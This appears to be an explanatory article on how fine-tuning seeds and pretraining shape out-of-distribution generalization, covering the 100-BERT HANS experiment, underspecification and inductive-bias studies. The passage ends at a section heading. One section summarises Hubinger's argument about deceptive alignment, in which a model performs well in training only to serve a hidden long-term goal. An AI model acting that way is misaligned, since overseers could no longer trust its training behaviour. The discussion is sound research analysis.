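# Random seeds and out-of-distribution generalization in fine-tuned pretrained models

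## How fine-tuning works, what a random seed changes, and how a test tells two rules apart

Most current language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from a very large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained network further on a much smaller set of examples of a particular task. Both stages use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the random seed. Fine-tuning the same network on the same examples with different seeds produces different networks. These networks usually perform about equally well on new examples of the kind they saw in training, but they can perform very differently from each other on other kinds of examples. Researchers disagree about where that difference comes from and whether better pretraining eliminates it.

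### From pretrained weights to a classifier

A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies its input by to produce an output. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

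Much of the research on seeds uses BERT, a Google model from 2018. Its standard version has 110 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They trained the network to fill in hidden words and to tell whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text. The right answers to both exercises come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything. Training took a million steps, or about forty passes over the text, and produced weights that can serve as the starting point for many tasks.

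Turning those weights into a classifier takes one addition, a new output layer. BERT condenses its input into a list of 768 numbers, C, and the new layer, W, holds a row of 768 weights for each possible label. Multiplying C by a row gives that label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

With three labels, the new layer has 2,304 weights, the only ones pretraining has not already set. Fine-tuning then adjusts every weight in the network to raise the probability of the correct label. Devlin and colleagues make three passes over the labelled data in batches of 32, which comes to roughly 37,000 steps on a data set of about 390,000 examples. Each of their fine-tuning results takes at most an hour to produce on a single Google accelerator, while pretraining took four days on several accelerators.

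### What the seeds change

The fine-tuning seed fixes the starting values of the new output layer, which the software draws at random from a narrow bell curve around zero. It also fixes the order of the training examples. Order matters because each step updates the weights left by the previous step, so the same examples in a different order change the weights differently. Dropout, a standard technique, adds more randomness by randomly switching off a share of the network's internal activations at every step (a tenth of them in BERT). Training code normally draws the dropout pattern from the same stream of random numbers, although papers on seeds tend to list only the output layer and the data order.

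Changing the seed introduces only a very small disturbance. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used the larger version of BERT on tasks with two labels, where the new output layer makes up 0.0006% of the weights. They gave the output layer and the data order separate seeds and ran every combination of the two, which lets an experimenter vary one while holding the other fixed.

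A pretraining seed affects much more than a fine-tuning seed does, because it sets the initial values of all the weights and the order of the whole pretraining text. Studying its effect requires pretraining the model again from scratch, which takes so much compute that most published work on BERT uses a single set of weights released by Google. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the pretraining 25 times, at about 4.5 days on 16 chips per run, and released all 25 models. They argued that an experiment on one released model supports conclusions about that model, but gives little evidence about what the same training procedure would produce if repeated. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, reduced the compute needed by using small networks. They pretrained 278 of them on artificial statements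 about the positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and the data order. Their fine-tuning seed controls only the data order, so "fine-tuning seed" means slightly different things in different papers.

A run is one complete training with one pretraining seed and one fine-tuning seed. Seed variance is the variance of a score across runs that differ only in their seeds. If a hundred runs start from the same released weights, they share a pretraining seed, so their spread doesn't measure that seed's effect. Sellam and colleagues add a third source of chance, the test sample, because some of the difference between two runs' scores on a finite test comes from which questions happened to be on it.

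### Sentence inference and two kinds of accuracy

Many of these experiments use natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to answer "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, one pair from the standard training set has the premise "Finally she turned back to him" and the hypothesis "She turned to him", so the correct label is entailment.

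That training set is MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of English text, including travel guides, telephone conversations and fiction. They showed each premise to a paid worker, who wrote one sentence that had to be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that could not be true. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, plus held-out pairs that four other workers labelled as a check.

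In-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out pairs produced by the same process as its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on examples produced by a different process. The distinction is not always sharp. MNLI has a second test section drawn from five genres that do not occur in the training data, and the best of the early models that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI alone scored 72.1% there and 72.3% on the familiar genres. The topics had changed, but workers had written the hypotheses under much the same instructions, and what the model had learned from the training pairs worked about as well on both. An OOD test can help identify the rule a model follows only if the change in the data makes the candidate rules give different answers.

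Accuracy is also an average, so two runs can have the same accuracy and give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) therefore also measures consistency, the share of test items on which two runs give the same answer. In the paper's illustration, two runs both score 60% but agree on only 20% of the items. The possible disagreement shrinks at high accuracy, because two runs that each score 84% must both be right on at least 68% of the items.

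### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a training set contains only two kinds of sentence pair. In the first, the hypothesis repeats part of the premise and follows from it, as in the premise "The judge danced and the senator ran" and the hypothesis "The senator ran". In the second, the hypothesis introduces new words and does not follow, as in "The judge danced" and "The lawyer slept". One rule, the meaning rule, labels a pair "entailment" when the premise makes the hypothesis true. Another, the overlap rule, labels a pair "entailment" when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, regardless of what the sentences mean.

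Both rules predict "entailment" for the first kind of pair, and neither does for the second. Both therefore score 100% in training, and a network that applied either one with full confidence would bring the loss down to zero. More pairs of the same two kinds, whether held out or added to the training data, would not distinguish the rules. A diagnostic set consists of pairs for which the rules give different answers, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". The overlap rule predicts "entailment" for this pair, and the meaning rule does not.

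The same thing happens with real networks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, size or position fit these pictures equally well, and a person would use shape. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to chance once the researchers controlled for position.

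### HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a diagnostic set for models trained on MNLI. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it to test for three heuristics, shallow rules that give the right answer on most of the training data and fail elsewhere. The lexical overlap heuristic is the overlap rule from the toy case. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. The three are nested because every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap.

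| Heuristic | A pair where it gives the right answer | A pair where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
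| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which it works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that are plausible in any combination, so that a model cannot rely on how plausible the hypothesis is. They also merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single label, "non-entailment", because the distinction was often unclear for these sentences. People find the test harder than MNLI but can still do it. Three linguists averaged 97%. Paid workers averaged 76% and were almost equally accurate on pairs where the heuristics work and pairs where they fail.

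MNLI is almost as ambiguous as the toy training set. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. A model that followed the heuristic wherever it applied, and got everything else right, would misclassify only those 261 pairs, or 0.07% of the training set. Even those pairs are weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could get them right by learning something about the word "not" and keep the heuristic for the rest.

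### What 0%, 50% and 100% mean

A model that scores 0% on the half of HANS where the heuristics fail must be applying a wrong rule every time, because guessing would produce some correct answers. The table gives the scores that several simple ways of answering would get.

| How the model answers | Pairs where the heuristic is right | Pairs where the heuristic is wrong | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|
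| By the meaning of the sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By the heuristic | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| By the heuristic on half the templates, by meaning on the others | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Three quite different models score 50% in the last column, which is why researchers report the two halves separately. Even 100% on the second half proves little without the score on the first. The star and moon network scores about 50% for another reason. It relies on position, so when position no longer goes with shape, it is right about half the time by chance. It seems to be guessing, although it always follows its rule. If the researchers had put every star where the moons used to be, the same network would have scored near 0%.

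Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. A model that scores 50% on the second half may be guessing at random, or it may handle some constructions by meaning and others by the heuristic, so one has to check the score on each template. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object and 39% on pairs built on a conjunction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist", then "The actor saw the doctor"). Averages over runs can also hide such differences. If five runs score 0% and five score 100%, the mean is 50%, although no run scored close to that.

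### What settles the choice of rule

Sometimes the data can settle which rule a model learns. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, most of the models did very well on HANS. But this may only move the ambiguity elsewhere. In a follow-up, they left some templates out of the added pairs, and BERT scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct label was entailment. All the passives in the added pairs were non-entailment cases, and BERT had probably learned to label any passive premise as non-entailment.

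No training set contains a deciding example for every pair of rules. When the data fit two rules equally well, the architecture can determine which one a run learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used position to tell the stars from the moons. Pretraining may also affect the outcome, since a fine-tuned model starts from weights that already reflect billions of words, and so may the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times and got nearly equal MNLI scores but widely different HANS scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that do equally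 well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues retrained the larger BERT several times on small data sets and kept the run with the best held-out score, but this doesn't guard against the problem if the rules agree on the held-out data too.

Word overlap is a simple example of a proxy, a feature or goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it later. If training rewards the intended goal and a proxy equally, good behavior in training doesn't show which one a system has learned, and a different seed might have produced the other.

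## The view that fine-tuning leaves the choice of rule to chance

One explanation for the differences between runs is that the fine-tuning seed determines which rule a model learns, because the pretrained weights and the fine-tuning data do not. On this view, pretraining would make fine-tuned models more accurate on average without making them alike.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the standard-size BERT released by Google on MNLI 100 times, with three passes over the data each time, and changed only the fine-tuning seed between runs.

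The runs behaved almost identically on held-out MNLI pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label on 93.1% of the pairs on average. Two models with 84% accuracy would agree on at most about 73% of the pairs if they made their mistakes independently, so these runs were mostly making the same mistakes. All 100 runs labelled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. Some of those 526 pairs are arguably mislabelled, and others require counting or knowledge of the world, but some of the errors appear to result from the overlap heuristic. In one such pair, the premise says that a man leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two names.

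The same runs differed much more on HANS, though mainly on one kind of pair. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 100 runs. For the pairs where the heuristic fails, it also shows the mean and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far runs typically fall from the mean.

| Heuristic | Range where the heuristic is right | Range where the heuristic is wrong | Mean where it is wrong | SD (points) |
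|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 93–98% | 5–55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subsequence | 98–100% | 1–14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent | 96–100% | 3–24% | 13% | 4 |

Five of the six categories were fairly consistent. The sixth, where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in a different arrangement and does not follow from it, contains five constructions:

| Construction | Example (the correct answer is "non-entailment") | Range | Mean | SD (points) |
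|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0–66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4–76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9–67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12–72% | 45% | 15 |
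| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0–4% | 1% | 1 |

To get the swaps right, a model only has to tell the subject of a sentence from its object. At least one run got almost all of them wrong, and another got about two thirds right. A researcher who fine-tuned BERT once could therefore conclude that it ignores word order or that it makes reasonable use of it, depending on the seed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's single BERT model scored 0% on the swaps, which is at the bottom of this wide range.

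The test is too large for chance to explain this spread. If a model had a 19% chance of getting each of the 1,000 swaps right, luck would move its score by only about 1.2 points, whereas these runs differ from their mean by 17. Every run scored at least 93% where the overlap heuristic gives the right answer, so the better runs weren't simply answering "non-entailment" more often on all sentences. Conjunctions are a partial exception, because the lowest run scored 72% on true entailments of that type. A general tendency to answer "non-entailment" to such sentences may account for some of the success on the false ones.

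The results on passives show that the seed does not determine everything. Every run made errors on at least 96% of the passive examples, such as inferring from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. Every run did just as badly on disjunctions, almost always inferring from sentences like "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" that the athletes saw the author. Changing the seed seems to produce only a limited range of models, and none of the 100 runs produced one that could handle these sentences. The runs shared their training data, architecture and pretrained weights, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the errors they had in common.

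However, the other categories look consistent partly because their scores are averages. The constituent category includes pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" followed by "The senators ran". Scores on this construction ranged from 14% to 70%, about as widely as on most of the overlap pairs. The category's average varies less because it also includes constructions on which every run scored close to zero. The seed therefore affects some sentence types in more than one category and hardly affects others.

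### Why such a small change could matter

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the shape of the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of a network's weights is a point and the loss is its height. Training moves downhill and tends to stop at a local minimum, a point where any small change to the weights would raise the loss. On their account, the landscape for MNLI has many minima that are about equally low. Some of these correspond to models that use word order and others to models that largely ignore it.

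A learner with a strong inductive bias, a tendency to favor one rule over another when the data fit both, could still end up in the same kind of minimum every time. McCoy and colleagues think that neural networks have only weak biases of this kind, so the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which rule a network learns. A tiny difference could spread because the random output layer affects the first corrections that training makes to the pretrained weights below it, and the runs begin to diverge at once.

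This explanation is plausible, but McCoy and colleagues did not test it, since they measured their models' answers and did not examine the loss landscape. Three passes over the data may also be too few for a run to reach a minimum, in which case some of the differences would reflect where training stopped. Later researchers asked whether fine-tuned BERT models lie in separate basins, regions of weight space within which models can be joined by straight lines without a rise in loss.

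If this explanation is right, stronger inductive biases might reduce the variation across seeds by making models favor some minima over others. Training on data that cover more linguistic phenomena might also help, because fewer minima would correspond to models that ignore one of those phenomena. McCoy and colleagues hope that this would also make models more like people, who learn similar grammar rules despite hearing quite different sentences as children.

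An earlier experiment gives some support to both cures. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained small networks from scratch to turn statements such as "My walrus can giggle" into questions such as "Can my walrus giggle?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb to the front or the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. The two rules give different questions for "My walrus that will eat can giggle", and the researchers left questions of that kind out of the training data. They trained 1,200 networks, with 100 random starting points for each combination of six architectures and two simplified versions of English.

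Accuracy often varied considerably between starting points, but the architecture mattered too. One type of network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), picked the first auxiliary nearly every time. With attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at individual words while it writes its answer, the GRU strongly favored the main verb's auxiliary. In another architecture, most networks followed the first-auxiliary rule, but one scored almost perfectly on the main-verb rule. All six architectures chose the main verb's auxiliary more often when verbs in the training language agreed with their subjects, which gave the networks a further clue to sentence structure. Richer data and a different architecture can therefore both change which rule a network is likely to learn. The plain GRU also shows that a strong bias is risky, because it can make every run learn the same wrong rule.

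Keeping the best run may not always work, because a seed that does well on one kind of unusual input can do badly on another. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) trained 50 networks to rewrite strings of 5 to 10 symbols with no repeats. All 50 scored above 99% on new strings of that kind, but on strings of 11 to 15 symbols their scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.60%. The network with the best score on long strings had the worst score on strings with repeated symbols, 45.70%, while the one that failed on long strings scored 98.55% on those. Across the 50 runs, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71. No network averaged more than 79.52% over the three unusual test sets.

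In both of these experiments, the networks started from random weights and learned from artificial data with deliberate gaps. The BERT result matters because the problem persisted with a pretrained model and ordinary English. All but a tiny fraction of the starting weights were the same in every run, and nobody had designed MNLI to hide the difference between the rules.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that models would vary even more if one repeated the pretraining as well. In Yang and Park's small networks, the pretraining seed did matter far more than the fine-tuning seed. However, only pretrained networks on the boundary between good and bad generalization were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed, which fits poorly with the view that fine-tuning leaves the choice of rule open.

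### Underspecification

The BERT runs are an example of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues define formally for any machine-learning pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training a predictor and checking that it works. Let P be the process that produces the training examples, each consisting of an input X and a correct answer Y. The risk of a predictor f is its average loss ℓ on examples from P:

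R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A held-out test estimates this number. Let F* be the set of predictors that the pipeline could learn whose risk is about the same and close to the lowest possible. The pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different members of F*. This does harm only if people use the predictors on data from a process other than P and the predictors behave differently there, because the held-out test gives no reason to choose one over another. When P is the process that produced MNLI, F* includes both a BERT run that gets 0% of the swaps right and one that gets 66% right.

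D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the unwanted behavior improves performance on data like the training data. If nearly all the photographs of cows in a data set show grass, a predictor that uses the grass may score better on held-out photographs than one that uses only the animal. The developer then has to give up some in-distribution accuracy to get the desired behavior. With an underspecified pipeline, F* contains a better-behaved predictor that scores just as well, but the pipeline does not reliably find it. The swaps fit this description, because some runs did much better on them without a visible drop in MNLI score. The passives are harder to classify, because none of the 100 runs handled them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could read them correctly and keep its MNLI score.

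Detecting underspecification requires a stress test, which measures something that average held-out accuracy leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for subgroups of the data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data from a different process, such as blurred photographs. A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. The researcher trains the same model several times with different seeds, confirms that held-out accuracy is nearly equal, and then compares the runs on the stress test. The spread between runs shows how much the pipeline leaves undetermined, whereas an ordinary robustness test measures how far the average score falls on difficult data.

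They applied this method to image recognition, among other fields. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch 50 times on a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger Google model, 30 times, starting each time from the same pretrained copy. In both groups, accuracy hardly varied between runs on ordinary test photographs, but it varied many times more on some artificially degraded photographs, such as pixelated ones. BiT coped better with degraded photographs on average, but its runs still differed. The BiT runs are the closest parallel to the BERT experiment, because they too shared all their pretrained weights.

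This could matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a camera type that was not. A hospital that bought a new type of camera would be relying on a property of the model that its developer had never checked. The same work includes a language-model experiment that varies the pretraining seed as well.

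Newer language models also depend on the seed, but the available results are less dramatic. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same instructions with three different seeds and tested them for human-like cognitive biases. The bias scores varied moderately between seeds, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied slightly less. The difference in seed variation between these two tests is much smaller than the difference between MNLI and HANS. But three runs can easily miss the extremes that 100 runs would show, and the bias tests were not designed to separate two rules that fit the same training data. For pretraining, a survey of earlier work in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes repeated runs as broadly stable, with some identifiable outliers. It also cites evidence that a language model can retain an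 identifiable trace of its training seed, so stable performance does not mean that training has erased all effects of the starting point.

### Path dependence and the goals a model acquires

In a 2022 forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger place seed variation in a wider framework based on path dependence, the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly alter how the final model generalizes, and the order in which the network learns things matters. A feature that develops early can make another with the same function unnecessary. On MNLI, for example, a network that learned the overlap heuristic first would have few errors left from which to learn a better rule. If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model regardless of what happens early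 on, and late changes may erase what the network learned first.

They are mainly interested in what this would mean for a system's goals. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Going right was a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose a future system could acquire either the goal or the proxy. If path dependence is high, which one it acquires could depend on some detail of early training, and two laboratories using almost the same recipe could get systems with different goals. Both laboratories would get systems with the same goal, whether good or bad, if path dependence is low.

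High path dependence would also have advantages. A goal that appeared halfway through training would probably still be there at the end, so developers could inspect an unfinished model and correct it. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of an agent that ends up with the wrong proxy in half of its training runs, and ask whether one could pause early and predict which runs would go wrong. With low path dependence, the same inspection could mislead developers, because later training might replace what they had found. Hebbar and Hubinger say they are mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low.

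Hubinger discusses the BERT experiment in a talk posted under his forum name, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), rather than in the post. He cites the 100 runs as evidence for high path dependence, arguing that something in the course of training must have led the same model and data to such different results. He adds that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often produces a good agent on one run and a useless one on the next.

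In the talk, Hubinger uses path dependence to think about deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which a model performs well in training only because this serves another goal it has. In his argument, the outcome depends on the order of events after the model acquires a rough proxy for the intended goal. If training perfects the proxy before the model learns that it is in training, the model ends up with the intended goal. If the model learns about its training first, performance could improve in two other ways. Training could replace the proxy with a reference to what the developers want, or it could turn the proxy into a long-term goal, which would give the model a reason to do well in training for the time being. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier because the correct reference is hard to find. A commenter, Robert Kirk, replied that this change may not be so small, since the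 model would already need to be able to plan far ahead. Nobody had observed this sequence in a real system, but it has the same structure as the HANS problem, in that all the resulting models do equally well in training.

Hubinger also gave evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic fails on new problems for a long time and then learns the exact method, apparently regardless of what it learned before. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data. The two procedures found particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the route training takes does not matter much. Overall, he leaned slightly toward low path dependence, despite the BERT result.

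The BERT result is weaker evidence for path dependence than it seems. One would also expect a spread among runs from a procedure that picked at random from all the models that fit the training data, if those models followed different rules, even though such a procedure would follow no path. Showing that early training determines the outcome would require examining the models partway through training to see whether their final behavior was already predictable. McCoy and colleagues report only the finished models. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish consistency between runs from consistency over the course of a run, and leave open how the two are related.

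Conversely, a model can be insensitive to its seed and still be easy to steer early in training. One commenter on their post trained a small network with a penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then removed the penalty. The network then classified the data differently from one that had never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. Another commenter did not want to call this path dependence, because random starting points would almost never lead to that result, though the disagreement is partly about words.

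Several people in the same discussion thought that the answer would differ between training processes. The BERT runs suggest that it can differ even within one process, since the seed had a large effect on subject-object swaps and almost none on passives. Ambiguous data alone therefore don't make the outcome random. In a simple example from Hubinger's talk, a network sees blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, and could learn to sort them by color or by shape. He reports that networks always learn to sort by color. If a learner's bias toward one rule is that strong, the seed doesn't affect which rule it learns, and pretraining might be able to create such a bias.

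## The view that pretraining decides which rule a model prefers

A second view is that pretraining makes a model favor one rule when the fine-tuning data do not. After processing billions of words, a model may tend to rely more on grammar than on surface details such as which words occur. If that tendency is strong enough, the model should learn the same rule in every fine-tuning run, whatever the seed.

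### How the preference changes with the amount of text

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by deliberately making the training data ambiguous. Their networks learned to classify sentences as 1 or 0. In each training set, a surface feature and a linguistic feature always occurred together, so a network could use either. The networks were then tested on a diagnostic set, where the correct label followed the linguistic feature. In the example below, the surface feature is the word "the", and the linguistic feature is a main verb ending in "-ing".

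| Use and label | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 1 | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training, 0 | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test, 1 | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
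| Test, 0 | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

To use the linguistic feature, a network has to identify the main verb among several. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The researchers scored each run by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels. The score is 1 if the run always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If a run follows the linguistic rule on a share *a* of the sentences in each class, its score is 2*a* − 1, so a share of three quarters gives a score of 0.5. As with a 50% score on HANS, a score of 0 could mean guessing or a mixture of the two rules.

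The networks were versions of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a larger pretraining corpus. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the standard-size RoBERTa that its developers had released, pretrained on about 30 billion words by their estimate.

The researchers first checked that each network could learn each feature without a competing feature. Nearly all could, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. But on the ambiguous tasks, all twelve of the researchers' own networks mostly followed the surface rule. Only the released RoBERTa favored the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Networks therefore needed much less pretraining data to represent the linguistic features than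 to prefer them.

A further experiment tested how many counterexamples it took before the networks stopped using the surface rule. The researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences that contradicted the rule. Networks pretrained on a billion words needed between 10 and 30 such sentences to switch to the linguistic rule, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100. Networks pretrained on only a million words never switched completely.

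The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most of the networks ignored sentence length in favor of a linguistic feature, even when no sentences contradicted the length rule. They strongly tended to use title case (capital letters at the start of words). The released RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the", although that word predicted the training labels perfectly.

These results support the view for average behavior, but they provide little evidence about the effect of seeds. Warstadt and colleagues did 3,471 fine-tuning runs, but no two differed only in the fine-tuning seed. For each network and training set, they used three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. The released RoBERTa's mixed results with no contradicting sentences come from at most 60 runs, covering 20 tasks at three learning rates. It may have followed one rule reliably on some tasks and the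 other rule on others, or the rule it followed may have varied within a task. The comparison between one billion and 30 billion words of pretraining also depends on a single network at the larger size, whose pretraining text included news and web pages that the smaller sets lacked.

### How easily a network can use a feature

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that two quantities determine which feature a network prefers, and so why it would prefer the main verb to the word "the", but title case to grammar. One is how easily the network can extract each feature from its representation, the internal activations that encode the input. The other is how many training examples count against the wrong feature.

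They measured the first quantity in bits. Suppose two people have the same sentences, but only one has the labels and has to send them to the other. She sends a small block of labels first. Both then train the same network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, which is larger. A label to which the network gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The total is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL:

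MDL = Σ −log₂ p(label | sentence, labels in earlier blocks)

A network that learns a feature from a few examples soon predicts almost every label correctly, so the feature's minimum description length (MDL) stays small. Lovering and colleagues compared the target feature *t*, which determines the label, with a proxy *s* by the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t). A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. They measured evidence by the share of training examples that have the proxy without the target. In MNLI, these would be the pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic.

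Their simplest case used sequences of ten numbers, a small network with no pretraining, and 200,000 training examples. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the proxy took about 360 bits to encode and the target about 290, a proxy-to-target ratio of about 1.3. The network completely stopped relying on the proxy once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the target was that the first number equals the last, the target took nearly 400,000 bits and the ratio fell to about 0.001. The network then kept using the proxy even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. (The target took more than the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels uncompressed because the network overfitted the small early blocks and made confident mistakes on later ones.) *What they do when in doubt* (2020) reports that other networks were also more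 likely to follow the rule with the shorter description length when the data were ambiguous.

The pretrained models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one case, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the proxy was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the proxy, which gives a contradicting example. For each of 20 pairs of features, the researchers found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which a model became almost perfect at the task. This share tended to be smaller when the target was easier to extract relative to the proxy, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another Google model. For the pairs where the target was easiest to extract relative to the proxy, the models used the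 target even without contradicting examples.

This last result is the best evidence for the view, because nothing in the training data favored the target. It also suggests why BERT does badly on HANS. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy, so BERT does encode this information. Word overlap may be easier to extract, and few MNLI pairs contradict it.

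The measure is less independent of the result than it may appear. To compute it, the researchers trained all of the model's weights, and for the language tasks they estimated the target feature's difficulty from the same two kinds of sentence that distinguish the rules in fine-tuning. A low difficulty therefore means that the model learns quickly from contradicting examples. The ratio usually predicted behavior better than the target's difficulty alone, which suggests that competition between the features also matters. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) likewise treats such measurements as evidence of what a model tends to learn, after many researchers had criticized using them to measure what it has encoded.

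Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Testing that would require changing the pretraining. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) describes a suitable method, which is to pretrain a network on an artificial language built on a single structural principle and then train it on English, Japanese or Basque. But the study measured how well the network learned each language, not which of two rules it chose.

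The correlation also doesn't show that every run learned the same rule. Lovering and colleagues used three seeds at each level of evidence, but analyzed the overall trend rather than the differences between seeds. Even if all three runs agreed, they could have done so by chance. If each run had an 80% chance of learning the target, all three would learn it about half the time.

### Unfamiliar text and the few contradicting examples

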